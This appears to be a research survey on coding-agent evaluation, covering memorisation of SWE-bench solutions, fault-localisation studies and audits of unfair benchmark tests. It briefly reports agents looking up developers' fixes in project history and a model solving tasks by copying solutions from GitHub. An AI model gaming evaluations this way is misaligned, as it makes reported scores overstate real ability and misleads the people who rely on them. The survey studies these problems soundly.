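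Success on new problems in Python also appears to be a poor guide to how well an agent will handle old problems in an unfamiliar language. Sharma and colleagues list scores on version 6 of LiveCodeBench of 84.1% for GPT-5.4 and 83.9% for Kimi K2.5. As agents in the four esoteric languages, the same models averaged 99.7% and 11.3%. The two benchmarks used different test conditions, and Kimi ran in a different harness from GPT-5.4, which may explain part of the gap.

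EvoEval turns HumanEval problems into related ones that require different behaviour. This makes a remembered solution wrong, which rewording alone would not do, but the new problem may also be harder. If "return the average of a list" becomes "return the average without the smallest and largest values", the program needs more steps and has a new edge case, a list of two items. A lower score could come from the added difficulty or from the model's reliance on a remembered solution. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how much the score falls for a model that never saw the original.

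*Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes a more direct test of whether models remember solutions to SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers gave a model the task's identifier and a few pieces of the bug report, but no access to the code. They added more pieces each round and checked whether the model produced correct details that were not in the prompt. For every model tested, they found such details in more than 65% of tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled specific parts of the fix or its tests.

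The 18% figure is the stronger evidence of memorisation. An identifier such as `django__django-11999` names the project, and a model that knows how Django is organised could work out which file to change from the bug report alone. The exact lines of a fix are harder to guess, though some fixes are so short and obvious that a model could produce them without having seen them.

Agents did worse when the same researchers disguised the repositories. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming files, classes and functions accounted for most of the drop, lowering the two models' scores by 6.4 and 6.0 points on its own. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions with the disguise and 37 without it, but ended up with the same fix.

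The lack of any drop on newer tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.4 mini solved only 19 of the 110 tasks created after its release (17.3%), with or without the disguise. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and random variation could easily offset a drop that small.

The number of actions is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks. If the new names had simply made code harder to search, the two increases should have been closer. The comparison is imperfect because the newer tasks were harder and already took more actions without the disguise.

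These results also show roughly how much familiarity contributes to the gap between old and new tasks. GPT-5.4 mini scored 29.5 points lower on the newer tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, while the disguise lowered its SWE-bench score by 11.2 points. If the disguise removed all the benefit of familiarity, the other 18 points most likely came from the newer tasks being harder. But familiarity may account for more than 11 points, because the disguise leaves the bug and the logic of its fix unchanged, and a model could still remember those.

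## Debugging with precise and with vague evidence

Debugging involves three tasks. Reproducing a failure means finding an input or steps that make it happen again. Fault localization means finding the lines of code that cause it. Repair means changing the code so that the failure stops and everything else still works. Agents often do all three in one run, but the hidden tests check only the repair, so a pass doesn't show whether the agent identified the cause.

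Suppose a shop has a program that reports the average value of a day's orders, using the two-line `average` function:

```python
def totals_on(orders, day):
    return [o.total for o in orders if o.date > day]

def daily_average(orders, day):
    return average(totals_on(orders, day))
```

A user reports that the program crashes when they ask for today's figure. Entering today's date reproduces the crash, and Python prints a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress at the time, which ends at the division in `average`. But the fault is in `totals_on`, which uses `>` where it should use `==` and so selects orders from days after the one entered. There are no orders after today, so `average` receives an empty list.

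An agent could stop the crash by making `average` return 0 for an empty list. If the only test checks that the program no longer crashes, this patch passes, but the shop sees an average of 0 on a day with plenty of sales. Many such patches have passed on SWE-bench because the tests were weak. An agent can also find the right line and repair it badly. If it replaces `>` with `>=`, today's figure is correct, but the figures for earlier days include later orders.

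To measure diagnosis on its own, researchers ask for the faulty lines and score them separately from any patch.

### One planted fault in a short program

Debugging is easiest when the program is short, has a single fault, and comes with a complete description of what it should do. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) started from correct Python solutions to 150 LeetCode problems and made each faulty version by changing one expression on one line. They used five kinds of change: a number off by one, a wrong arithmetic operator, an altered condition, a wrong variable, or a constant in place of the returned value. They kept a change only if it made at least one test fail, which left 610 faulty versions of 144 programs. These were typically 12 to 14 lines long.

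The agent received the problem description and the code with numbered lines, and was told that the program contained one injected bug. It had to name the line most likely to contain the bug. It did not see the failing test and did not have to repair the code.

Daxerer and colleagues also rewrote every program in five ways that preserve its behaviour, much as ReCode does.

| Rewriting | What changes | Median increase in lines |
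|---|---|---|
| Rename | Single letters replace variable names | 0% |
| State and literals | Numbers become small calculations, and long expressions become several steps | 71% |
| Control flow | `for` loops become explicit iterator loops, conditions get double negations, and dead code appears | 169% |
| Distractors | Conditions that are always true, dead code and irrelevant comments | 400% |
| Maximal mix | Fourteen steps that combine and extend these changes | 450% |

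They kept a rewritten pair only if the correct version still passed all the tests, the faulty version failed in exactly the same way as before, and undoing the planted change fixed it. This left 3,022 rewritten faulty programs.

Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 99.9% of the faults in both the original and the rewritten programs. GPT-6 Luna found 98.2% in the originals and 96.7% in the rewritten ones, and Qwen3.8-27B found 98.8% and 97.9%. Renaming, extra steps and distractors made almost no difference. Most of the loss came from the two rewrites with double negations, which lowered Luna's accuracy by 2.1 and 3.8 points and Qwen's by 2.4 and 2.1.

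A double negation looks like this:

```python
if not (not (price < lowest)):
```

The line means the same as `if price < lowest`. Luna gave 116 wrong answers on the programs with double negations. In 91 of these cases, it had found the same fault in both of its attempts on the original program. In 65 of those 91, it now named a doubly negated condition as the fault, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The corresponding figure for Qwen was 45 of 66.

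These wrong answers are understandable, because the prompt had announced a planted bug and a stray `not` looks like one. Daxerer and colleagues offer the same explanation, since some of the faults they planted did add or remove a negation. The odd conditions might have attracted less attention if the prompt had not mentioned a bug, so the result may not apply to ordinary work on awkward but correct code.

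The size of the loss also depends on how answers are marked. In 47% of the rewritten programs, the faulty statement had been split across several lines, and Daxerer and colleagues accepted any of those lines. If they had accepted only the exact line with the planted change, Luna's loss from rewriting would have been 8.8 points instead of 1.5. The looser rule is clearly better, because they audited 135 of the answers that only it accepted, and in 133 of them the agent's explanation identified the planted fault.

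### What running the program adds

In two further settings, the agents could run short scripts to try the program on inputs they chose. They could also use an interactive debugger, which pauses a program at chosen lines so the user can inspect variables and step through the code. One prompt made these tools optional, and the other instructed the agent to use them before answering. The table shows the results on the rewritten programs.

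| Model | Found, no tools (%) | Found, optional (%) | Found, instructed (%) | Tokens, no tools | Tokens, optional | Tokens, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1,700 | 4,900 | 32,200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 2,000 | 3,300 | 55,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.9 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 5,000 | 38,300 | 73,500 |

The instruction to use tools removed 63% of Luna's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen's, but it multiplied the tokens per run by 15 to 27. Sol used 18 times as many tokens without improving.

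The dollar cost rose less, by a factor of 3.4 to 5.0, because providers charge less for text they have already processed. Per 1,000 rewritten programs, giving Luna optional tools raised the cost from $0.32 to $0.38, and it found about 15 more faults. Instructing it to use the tools raised the cost to $1.60, and it found about 6 more. Sol without tools cost $3.41, found about 11 more than Luna did with the instruction, and was much faster, so the better choice depends on whether time or money matters more.

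When tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in only 0.2% to 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs. Sol and Qwen usually ran a short script instead. Luna used no tool in 88% of its runs, and those runs contributed about 0.7 of the 1.5 points it gained in this setting, so running code can't account for the whole gain. The longer prompt may have led Luna to reason more carefully, or part of the gain may be chance. The experiment had no setting in which agents could run scripts but not use the debugger, so the debugger's separate effect is unknown.

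*debug-gym* (2025) introduced an environment in which agents could use pdb, Python's standard debugger. According to Daxerer and colleagues, access to pdb lowered the repair rates of two earlier models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on real software issues, but raised those of o1-preview, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can all reason before answering. They also cite a later system, InspectCoder, which repaired 67.9% of its programs when extra software managed the debugger for the model, but only 25.7% when the model controlled pdb directly.

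A debugger is harder to use than a script because the agent must track where the program has paused and which commands are valid there. Long outputs can also crowd out more useful text. *debug-gym* attributes its agents' weak performance to a shortage of step-by-step debugging records in training data. This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the training data.

In the newer experiment, Sol and Luna used the debugger in every run when instructed to, and their accuracy did not fall. But the programs were so short that the agents had little left to learn by stepping through them. A debugger may help more in a large project, where reading the code alone explains less of the program's behavior.

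### Why earlier models lost track of faults

*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect from rewriting. The researchers planted simple faults in Python and Java programs that averaged 250 lines, and asked ten models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, to find them. Whenever a model found a fault, the researchers rewrote the program without changing its behaviour and asked it again. In 78% of cases, the model no longer found the fault.

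Dead code impaired the models' debugging more than misleading comments or variable names did. With dead code added, the models found only 20.4% of the faults they had found before, compared with 25.6% for misleading comments and 29.0% for misleading variable names. Changing the order of the functions, tested only in Java, cut accuracy by 83%.

One of the programs placed queens on a chessboard so that none could attack another, and the planted fault made it stop checking a diagonal one row too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found this fault in the original program. Haroon and colleagues then renamed the main function `howManyQueens` and the board `final_result`, and added a comment that described the code as counting queens. In this version, the model instead blamed a harmless-looking line that added an empty list to the results.

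The 78% is a share of only the faults the model found the first time, so it is not a drop in overall accuracy. Chance also accounts for some of it. If a model had a 40% chance of finding each fault on every attempt, however the code was written, then on a second attempt it would miss 60% of the faults it had found on the first. Chance probably explains less than that, because a model finds some real faults almost every time. Repeating the question on the unaltered programs would show how much of the 78% is due to chance.

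The models may also have miscounted lines. They had to give a line number, and the published prompt does not mention numbered lines. If they had to count lines themselves, mistakes would become more likely towards the end of a long file. This could help explain why 56% of the faults they found were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% in the last. But it can't explain the effect of renaming variables, because renaming doesn't change line numbers.

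Daxerer and colleagues suggest three reasons why their losses were so much smaller than those of Haroon and colleagues: the latter counted only faults the model had already found, used longer programs, and tested mostly older models. The way of counting seems to matter least. In 91 of about 2,400 runs (roughly 4%) on the two rewritings Luna handled worst, it missed a fault it had previously found twice. This measure is similar to Haroon and colleagues', but the result is far below their 78%. Program length and model age are more likely explanations, but separating their effects would require running current models on the 250-line programs.

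Daxerer and colleagues also cite an experiment on repairing 438 real Java bugs, in which models produced 49% fewer correct patches after the code had been rewritten. Many of those patches edited the inserted dead code or the rewritten conditions. In another experiment they cite, on only 16 heavily disguised LeetCode programs, optional tools raised Qwen 3.6's repair rate from 78.0% to 94.8% but GPT-5.4's only from 91.3% to 91.7%. This is consistent with the localization results, in which tools helped most when a model couldn't reliably follow the code by reading it.

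### Real failures in distributed systems

A distributed system is software that runs on several machines, which coordinate by exchanging messages. Its failures are hard to diagnose because the machine that shows the problem may not be the one that caused it, and the problem may appear only when events happen in a particular order. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 past failures from 11 such systems, including Kubernetes, Kafka and ZooKeeper.

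The agent received the user's report, any attached logs, and the code as it was before the fix. It had to name the blocks of code responsible, without repairing them. Three people studied the developers' fix for each failure and marked the lines that had caused the failure. The marked blocks had a median length of four lines, and 46% of the failures involved more than one block.

Agents were told to avoid long tests and rely mainly on reading the code, so they usually had no quick way to reproduce the failure or check a diagnosis. In early runs, some agents looked up the developers' fix in the project's later history, so Jiang and colleagues removed that history.

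A failure report can focus on a different part of the program from the one at fault. In one failure of ZooKeeper, a service that keeps the same data on several servers, server C writes a change to its disk, but servers A and B restart before receiving it and carry on without it. When C restarts later, it reapplies the change and holds data that A and B lack. The report is about how the servers elect a leader, but according to Jiang and colleagues, the underlying fault is in `ZooKeeperServer.shutdown`, which keeps an old copy of the database in memory through a restart.

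The paper's main measure is block coverage, the share of marked blocks that a diagnosis identifies. One excerpt in the paper marks two blocks for the ZooKeeper failure, one in `shutdown` and one in a function that reads the latest logged change. A diagnosis naming only the `shutdown` block would then have a coverage of 50%. Elsewhere, the paper gives only the `shutdown` block, which would put the same diagnosis at 100%. Block precision is the share of named blocks that are correct, so a diagnosis naming `shutdown` and three unrelated blocks would have a precision of 25%.

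The table shows results for six of the 13 models that Jiang and colleagues ran in the same simple harness, with three attempts per failure. "File coverage" is the share of the marked files that the agent identified. All figures are percentages.

| Model | File coverage | Block coverage | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1 | 72.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5 | 71.8 | 49.0 |
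| GPT-5.5 | 86.2 | 70.0 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7 | 50.8 | 54.5 |
| o4-mini | 64.2 | 42.1 | 37.3 |

Astra's lead over Opus is far too small to be meaningful, since the 95% interval for each model's block coverage spans about 13 points. Both models usually found the right file but were less reliable at finding the right lines, and more than half of the blocks they named were not among the marked blocks.

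An agent can raise its coverage by naming more code. GPT-5.2-Codex covered 59.5% of blocks in the simple harness and 49.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the simple harness, however, it also named more blocks per diagnosis (2.3 compared with 1.6) and was less precise. A developer who has to check every suggestion might prefer the shorter list.

The scores are probably a little too low, because a bug can have more than one reasonable explanation. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 diagnoses by GPT-5.4 that scored zero. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, while four correctly explained the failure but blamed a different place in the code. In a larger sample, two AI reviewers agreed that agents had correctly located 4.5% of the blocks counted as missed, which would add 2.3 points to coverage. Using GPT-6 Astra as the only reviewer would have added 7.2 points, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

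The content of the report made a large difference. Of the 120 cases, 75 had no usable stack trace. The table compares two groups of these failures, with block coverage in per cent.

| Report, without a stack trace | Failures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a faulty method | 16 | 82.8 | 94.8 |
| Names no causal code | 42 | 44.9 | 65.6 |

Astra did better than the older model in both groups. It removed about 70% of the older model's shortfall when the report named a faulty method, but only 38% when the report named no causal code. However, the first group had only 16 failures, so its average would drop by about 6 points if all three attempts at one failure went from completely right to completely wrong.

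### Different answers and early commitment

The same agent can diagnose the same failure correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Jiang and colleagues call a failure flaky for a model if its block coverage varied by more than 20 points across the three attempts. Of the 120 failures, 14 were flaky for Astra, 19 for Opus 5.5 and 36 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

They suggest that weak reports make diagnoses less stable. Without a stack trace, GPT-5.5 was flaky on 12 of the 42 failures whose reports named no causal code, and on 2 of the 16 whose reports named a faulty method. This difference could easily be due to chance. It would also be expected even if the report didn't directly affect stability, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary.

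Instability across attempts does not explain most of what Astra missed, either. Always picking the best of its three attempts would raise its coverage from 72.6% to only 76.5%, and Opus's from 71.8% to 78.4%.

In some cases, a small difference in the search decided the outcome. In one attempt to diagnose another ZooKeeper failure, a model searched the servers' logs for messages about elections and then blamed the code that manages connections. In another attempt, the same model searched the same logs for errors and found the faulty function. Neither a model nor a person could easily know in advance which search would work. The problem is that an agent can form a coherent explanation based on the first code it finds and then stop looking.

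Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision. To measure it, they checked whether the final diagnosis in each of 124 runs included either of the first two source files the agent had opened. It did in 98 runs. In the other 26, which they call late recoveries, the diagnosis included only files the agent had opened later. Of the 80 successful runs, only 9 were late recoveries.

These figures alone are weak evidence that agents commit too early, because staying with an early file is the right decision when the fault is there. They imply that 71 of the 98 runs that stayed with an early file succeeded, compared with 9 of the 26 that moved on. At most 27 of the 124 runs (22%) failed because they stayed with an early file, and some of those probably failed for another reason, such as that the agent blamed the wrong lines in the right file. The runs that moved on may have done worse because their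 faults were harder to find.

The sample is also unbalanced. Of the 124 runs, 103 used the OpenCode harness, and the main experiment tested no model newer than GPT-5.2-Codex in that harness, so the figures are of little use for judging Astra or Opus 5.5. The individual cases are better evidence that early commitment happens, but they don't show how often.

A wrong diagnosis can misdirect a later repair. Jiang and colleagues tested this on six failures for which the same model had produced both a good and a bad diagnosis. A repair agent tried to fix each failure three times with each diagnosis and three times with none. It edited a marked block in 9 of 18 attempts with the good diagnosis, 2 of 18 with none, and 0 of 18 with the bad one. The good diagnosis also cut the average cost per attempt from $2.02 to $1.34.

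With six failures, the difference between no diagnosis and a bad one could be chance, but the benefit of a good diagnosis looks real. The pilot's patches were not tested, so some outside the marked blocks may have fixed the problem, and some inside them may not have.

### Vague reports and harder bugs

GPT-6.1 Sol found 99.9% of the planted faults in LeetCode programs, while GPT-6 Astra covered 65.6% of the marked blocks in distributed systems when a report had neither a stack trace nor the name of any causal code. The two tests differed in almost every other way too, so the gap may not be due to vague evidence. The LeetCode programs were about 13 lines long, with a complete specification and exactly one faulty expression each. The distributed systems are huge and have no complete specification, and many of their faults span several places. The tests also used different models and scoring.

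The comparison within DistDebug-Bench avoids some of these problems, because the model, harness and scoring were the same for both groups. But the two groups of reports describe different bugs. People who name the faulty method may have already worked out part of the answer, which is easier when the cause is close to the symptom. Some of Astra's 29-point gap could therefore come from harder bugs.

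Reports that don't name the code at fault can still be detailed. The benchmark has 50 such reports, with or without a stack trace, but only 24 of all 120 reports contain no code names at all, so at least 26 of the 50 must name other code. Those names can send an agent to the wrong place, so low scores in this group may reflect misleading details as much as missing ones.

A fairer test would delete the method names from the 16 reports that have them and run the same agents again, keeping the bug and the code the same. Researchers use this kind of paired comparison to study ambiguous requests.

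Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, came close to this. They asked four models to find the faulty lines for 395 real bugs from six Java projects, collected in Defects4J, with and without the original bug report. They also tested the models on HumanEval-Java, a set of 163 short programs with planted bugs and no reports. A model had to name every faulty line and no others, and could not run any code. The table gives pass@10, in per cent.

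| Model | HumanEval-Java, code only | Defects4J, code only | Defects4J, with bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.7 | 5.8 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.4 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7 | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.2 | 5.3 | 15.0 |

The bug report made the models three to four times as likely to find exactly the right lines. The bugs were the same with and without the report, so harder bugs can't explain the difference. Defects4J has been public for years, so the report may also have helped the models remember a published fix. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the models had already seen the data.

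Without a report, the same models did 9 to 19 times better on the short programs than on the real projects, as the first two columns show. Because the code itself matters this much, comparing scores on short programs with scores on large systems is a very poor way to measure the effect of vague evidence.

The Defects4J experiment compares results with and without a report. Removing the report is a much bigger change than making it less precise, because the model is no longer told what went wrong. The experiment also used models from 2024 and 2025, and current agents can search a project and run its code, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

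The report helped mostly with small faults. With it, Gemini's pass@10 rose from 10.1% to 46.1% on files with one faulty line and from 4.8% to 11.2% on files with two. On files with four or more, pass@10 was zero with and without the report. Strict scoring makes long faults especially hard, because a model that names three of four faulty lines gets no credit.

Reports also made the answers more consistent. Xiao and colleagues put each question to the model 13 times and measured how often two answers named exactly the same lines. For a typical bug, adding the report raised this from 36% to 72% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 49% to 58% for Gemini. But agreement is a poor guide to correctness. On the short programs, GPT-4.1 mini typically gave the same answer all 13 times, yet it found the right lines for only about half of the bugs.

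## When a failed test is the benchmark's fault

A failed hidden test usually counts against the model. That is unfair when the request leaves a choice open and the test accepts only one answer.

Suppose the request is "Write each customer's mean order value to `report.csv`", and the test data has one customer with orders of 2, 3 and 10. A model's program writes a file with the columns `customer` and `mean`, and puts 5.0 in the second. The hidden test is:

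```python
row = next(csv.DictReader(open("report.csv")))
assert float(row["avg_order"]) == 5.0
```

The program has the right value, but the test stops with an error because the file has no column called `avg_order`. Even a perfect programmer could only guess that name unless it appears somewhere in the project.

A model that has seen the original code in training can reproduce the missing detail without guessing. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them like this one, and two models each solve 72 of the 80 fair tasks. One model guesses the detail correctly in 5 of the other 20 and scores 77%. The other reproduces it from its training data in 15 and scores 87%. Their scores differ by 10 points even though they are equally good at programming.

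OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1 or 4.2. This gave the model an advantage, even if it learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes and not from the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Memory probably explains some of these successes, though other tasks may have been easier to guess than OpenAI thought.

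### Tasks that every model failed

Most models should fail a task whose tests require something missing from the request, so the tasks that all models fail are a good place to look for faulty tests. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, 865 tasks from four benchmarks. Each model wrote one program per task, and all six failed on 114 tasks. The researchers then read the programs and the failed tests for those tasks one by one.

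They found four recurring patterns, and some tasks had more than one. The table gives the number of tasks with each pattern, and the column headings give the number that every model failed. BigCodeBench-Hard is the hardest part of BigCodeBench.

| Pattern | HumanEval (1) | MBPP (2) | LiveCodeBench (35) | BigCodeBench-Hard (76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a different, more familiar problem | 1 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
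| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 0 | 1 | 31 | 35 |
| Wrong output format | 0 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Mishandled edge case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 27 |

The HumanEval task is a clear case of model error. Given a string of square brackets, the program must decide whether some of them, read in order, form a balanced sequence with nesting. All six models treated this as the familiar problem of checking for balanced brackets, and wrote code that returned `True` as soon as it found one pair that seemed to be inside another. That code gives the wrong answer for strings such as `[[]`, where the outer bracket never closes.

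The 27 edge cases in BigCodeBench-Hard are harder to judge. In one, the program had to convert the files in a source folder to CSV. Every model converted only the files at the top level, but the test also required converting those in subfolders. Sharifloo and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention subfolders, so whether to include them could as easily be a choice the request left open as an edge case the models mishandled.

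They also report that many failures in BigCodeBench-Hard came from vague requests combined with narrow tests, such as those that expected particular column names in a CSV file. They give no count of these failures, so their results don't show how many of the 76 were the models' fault.

Two other findings suggest that the number is substantial. First, models failed more often on LiveCodeBench when the reference solution was long or complex, as one would expect if difficulty caused the failures, but on BigCodeBench-Hard this relationship was weak and not statistically significant. Second, Llama-3.3-70B had the most failures on HumanEval and MBPP but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard (101, compared with 109 for Claude Sonnet 4).

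Sharifloo and colleagues attribute Llama's success to reading requests literally. In one task, the program had to go through a range of network addresses. Claude skipped two that networks conventionally reserve, while Llama included every address, as requested. Claude's failure may not be the test's fault, since Claude departed from the wording. With only one program per task, a difference of eight tasks could also be due to chance.

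### How SWE-bench Verified came about

The original SWE-bench uses tests that developers wrote for their own fixes, often after a discussion that the agent never sees. In one issue, a scikit-learn user reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. The test required the function to raise a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on while reviewing the fix.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to look for such problems in 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% for these and other problems. SWE-bench Verified consists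 of 500 of the remaining tasks.

Counting only the harshest of the three developers' ratings for each task raises these percentages. If the developers had rated independently, each would have needed to flag only 27% of tasks for unfair tests to produce the 61% figure (1 − 0.73³). OpenAI acknowledged that the filter probably removed too many tasks, but accepted this in exchange for a cleaner benchmark.

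### The audit of the hardest 138 tasks

The filter still missed many faults. By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a separate team checked every problem they reported.

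OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For instance, one task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a fix without a function of that name fails before the tests check its behavior.

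In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one case, a developer had fixed three problems with SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function in a single change. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them, and unfair tests cause failures. If the same rate applied to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, about 297 would be faulty and 203 sound. An agent that scored 80.9% would then have passed at least 200 faulty tasks, which is hard to believe. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless reported the figure as a share of the benchmark's tasks. The audit supports a minimum of 82 faulty tasks in 500, or 16.4%, because it covered only 138 of them.

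Not everyone had found the benchmark so unreliable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier described its error rate as relatively low.

### An independent check of the whole set

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined all 500 tasks. They gave each issue and its tests to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models' answers were no. Among tasks that earlier reviews had classified, this method flagged 89% of the overspecified ones and 4% of the fair ones.

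It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. It flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best agents had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those agents had solved. A sample of hard tasks therefore contains a far higher share of unfair tests than the benchmark as a whole.

In one flagged task, a Django date field crashed when someone entered a very large year. The test requires the field to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

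Two models can make the same mistake, so Aggarwal and Hu also checked the models' verdicts by running code. They had Claude loosen the disputed requirements in the tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original versions, and 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches pass even when the originals were fair, so the researchers also had Claude loosen the tests for 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. For those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the passing patches came from five tasks.

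If all newly accepted patches were correct, the 30 best agents would each gain 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit, because a patch can pass a loosened test and still be wrong. The check is also not fully independent, since Claude both flagged the tasks and rewrote their tests.

### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks include written requirements alongside the issue. It withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

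This audit began with an automated filter that covered every task, so its results are shares of the whole set, unlike the February figure. The filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, agents with access to the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit would have missed any faults there.

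Some tasks were counted as "broken" because their tests were too easy. The agent review found this problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. Excluding these, about 23% to 25% of tasks are still broken, most of them because of overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions.

Other teams have checked the same 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or removed 480 tasks, but about half of these had faults in the grading software or the environment, such as running out of memory during a test. The table compares the estimates.

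| Check | What it counts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Any serious fault | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Any serious fault | 34.1% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Every task repaired or removed | 66% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Requirements missing from the instructions or contradicted by them | 21% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that would reject some reasonable fix | 35% |

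The teams disagree mostly because they counted different things. Aggarwal and Hu's definition is the broadest of those that concern only strict tests. It includes a test that rejects an unusual but reasonable fix, even if most developers would choose the fix it accepts. Their models also couldn't see the project's code, which sometimes settles details that the instructions leave open. It seems safe to say that at least a fifth of the tasks had tests that didn't match their instructions.

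The repairs are good evidence that these mismatches had caused failures. In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions seemed to call for `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent had solved the task, but all five systems tested did once the instructions said to remove `.app`. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had previously defeated every agent, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those.

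Models had still reached 80.3% on the original benchmark, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Weak tests and lucky guesses explain part of this, and copying explains more. During work on the new version, a frontier model solved 351 tasks by copying the developers' solution from GitHub. It solved only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked.

Overly strict tests also affect training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train agents. A model first flagged tests that seemed too strict. Coding agents then wrote a fix that followed the request but differed in the disputed detail, and the audit confirmed the fault only if the test rejected that fix. It found such faults in 1,091 tasks, or 48%. Reinforcement learning on these tasks can give no reward to a correct program and full reward to one that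 happens to guess the detail the test requires.

### What a sound measurement needs

An unfair test can also distort a paired comparison. If a test requires an unstated column name, a model will probably fail both the clear request and its ambiguous version, and the ambiguity will seem to have no effect. Researchers therefore need to check the original task before they alter it. The model must also be able to solve the original sometimes. *RealSWE* (2026), which rewrites SWE-bench tasks as realistic user requests, notes that tasks its best model never solved in their original form provide no baseline for measuring the effect of the rewrite.

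People should then check that each alteration did what the researchers intended. An alteration can easily fail to do this, as in Orchid's digits example, where the new wording clearly asked for a different program. The *SWE-Bench Pro V2* team used a stricter check for its repairs. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution wrote a program from the new instructions, and the team kept the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests.

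The same idea would work for ambiguous requests. Several programmers could each write a program from the altered request without seeing the original. If the request is ambiguous, some of their programs should behave differently from the others. Their choices would also give a rough estimate of how likely each reading is, which Orchid's definition of ambiguity leaves out.

The tests must accept every valid reading, but they should hold each program to one reading throughout. For "return the average of a list", the check could be:

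```python
def acceptable(program, readings, inputs):
    return any(
        all(program(x) == reading(x) for x in inputs)
        for reading in readings
    )
```

Here `readings` contains one correct program for the mean and one for the median. The order of `any` and `all` matters because a check that accepted either answer separately for each input would pass a program that returned the mean for some lists and the median for others, which no user wants.

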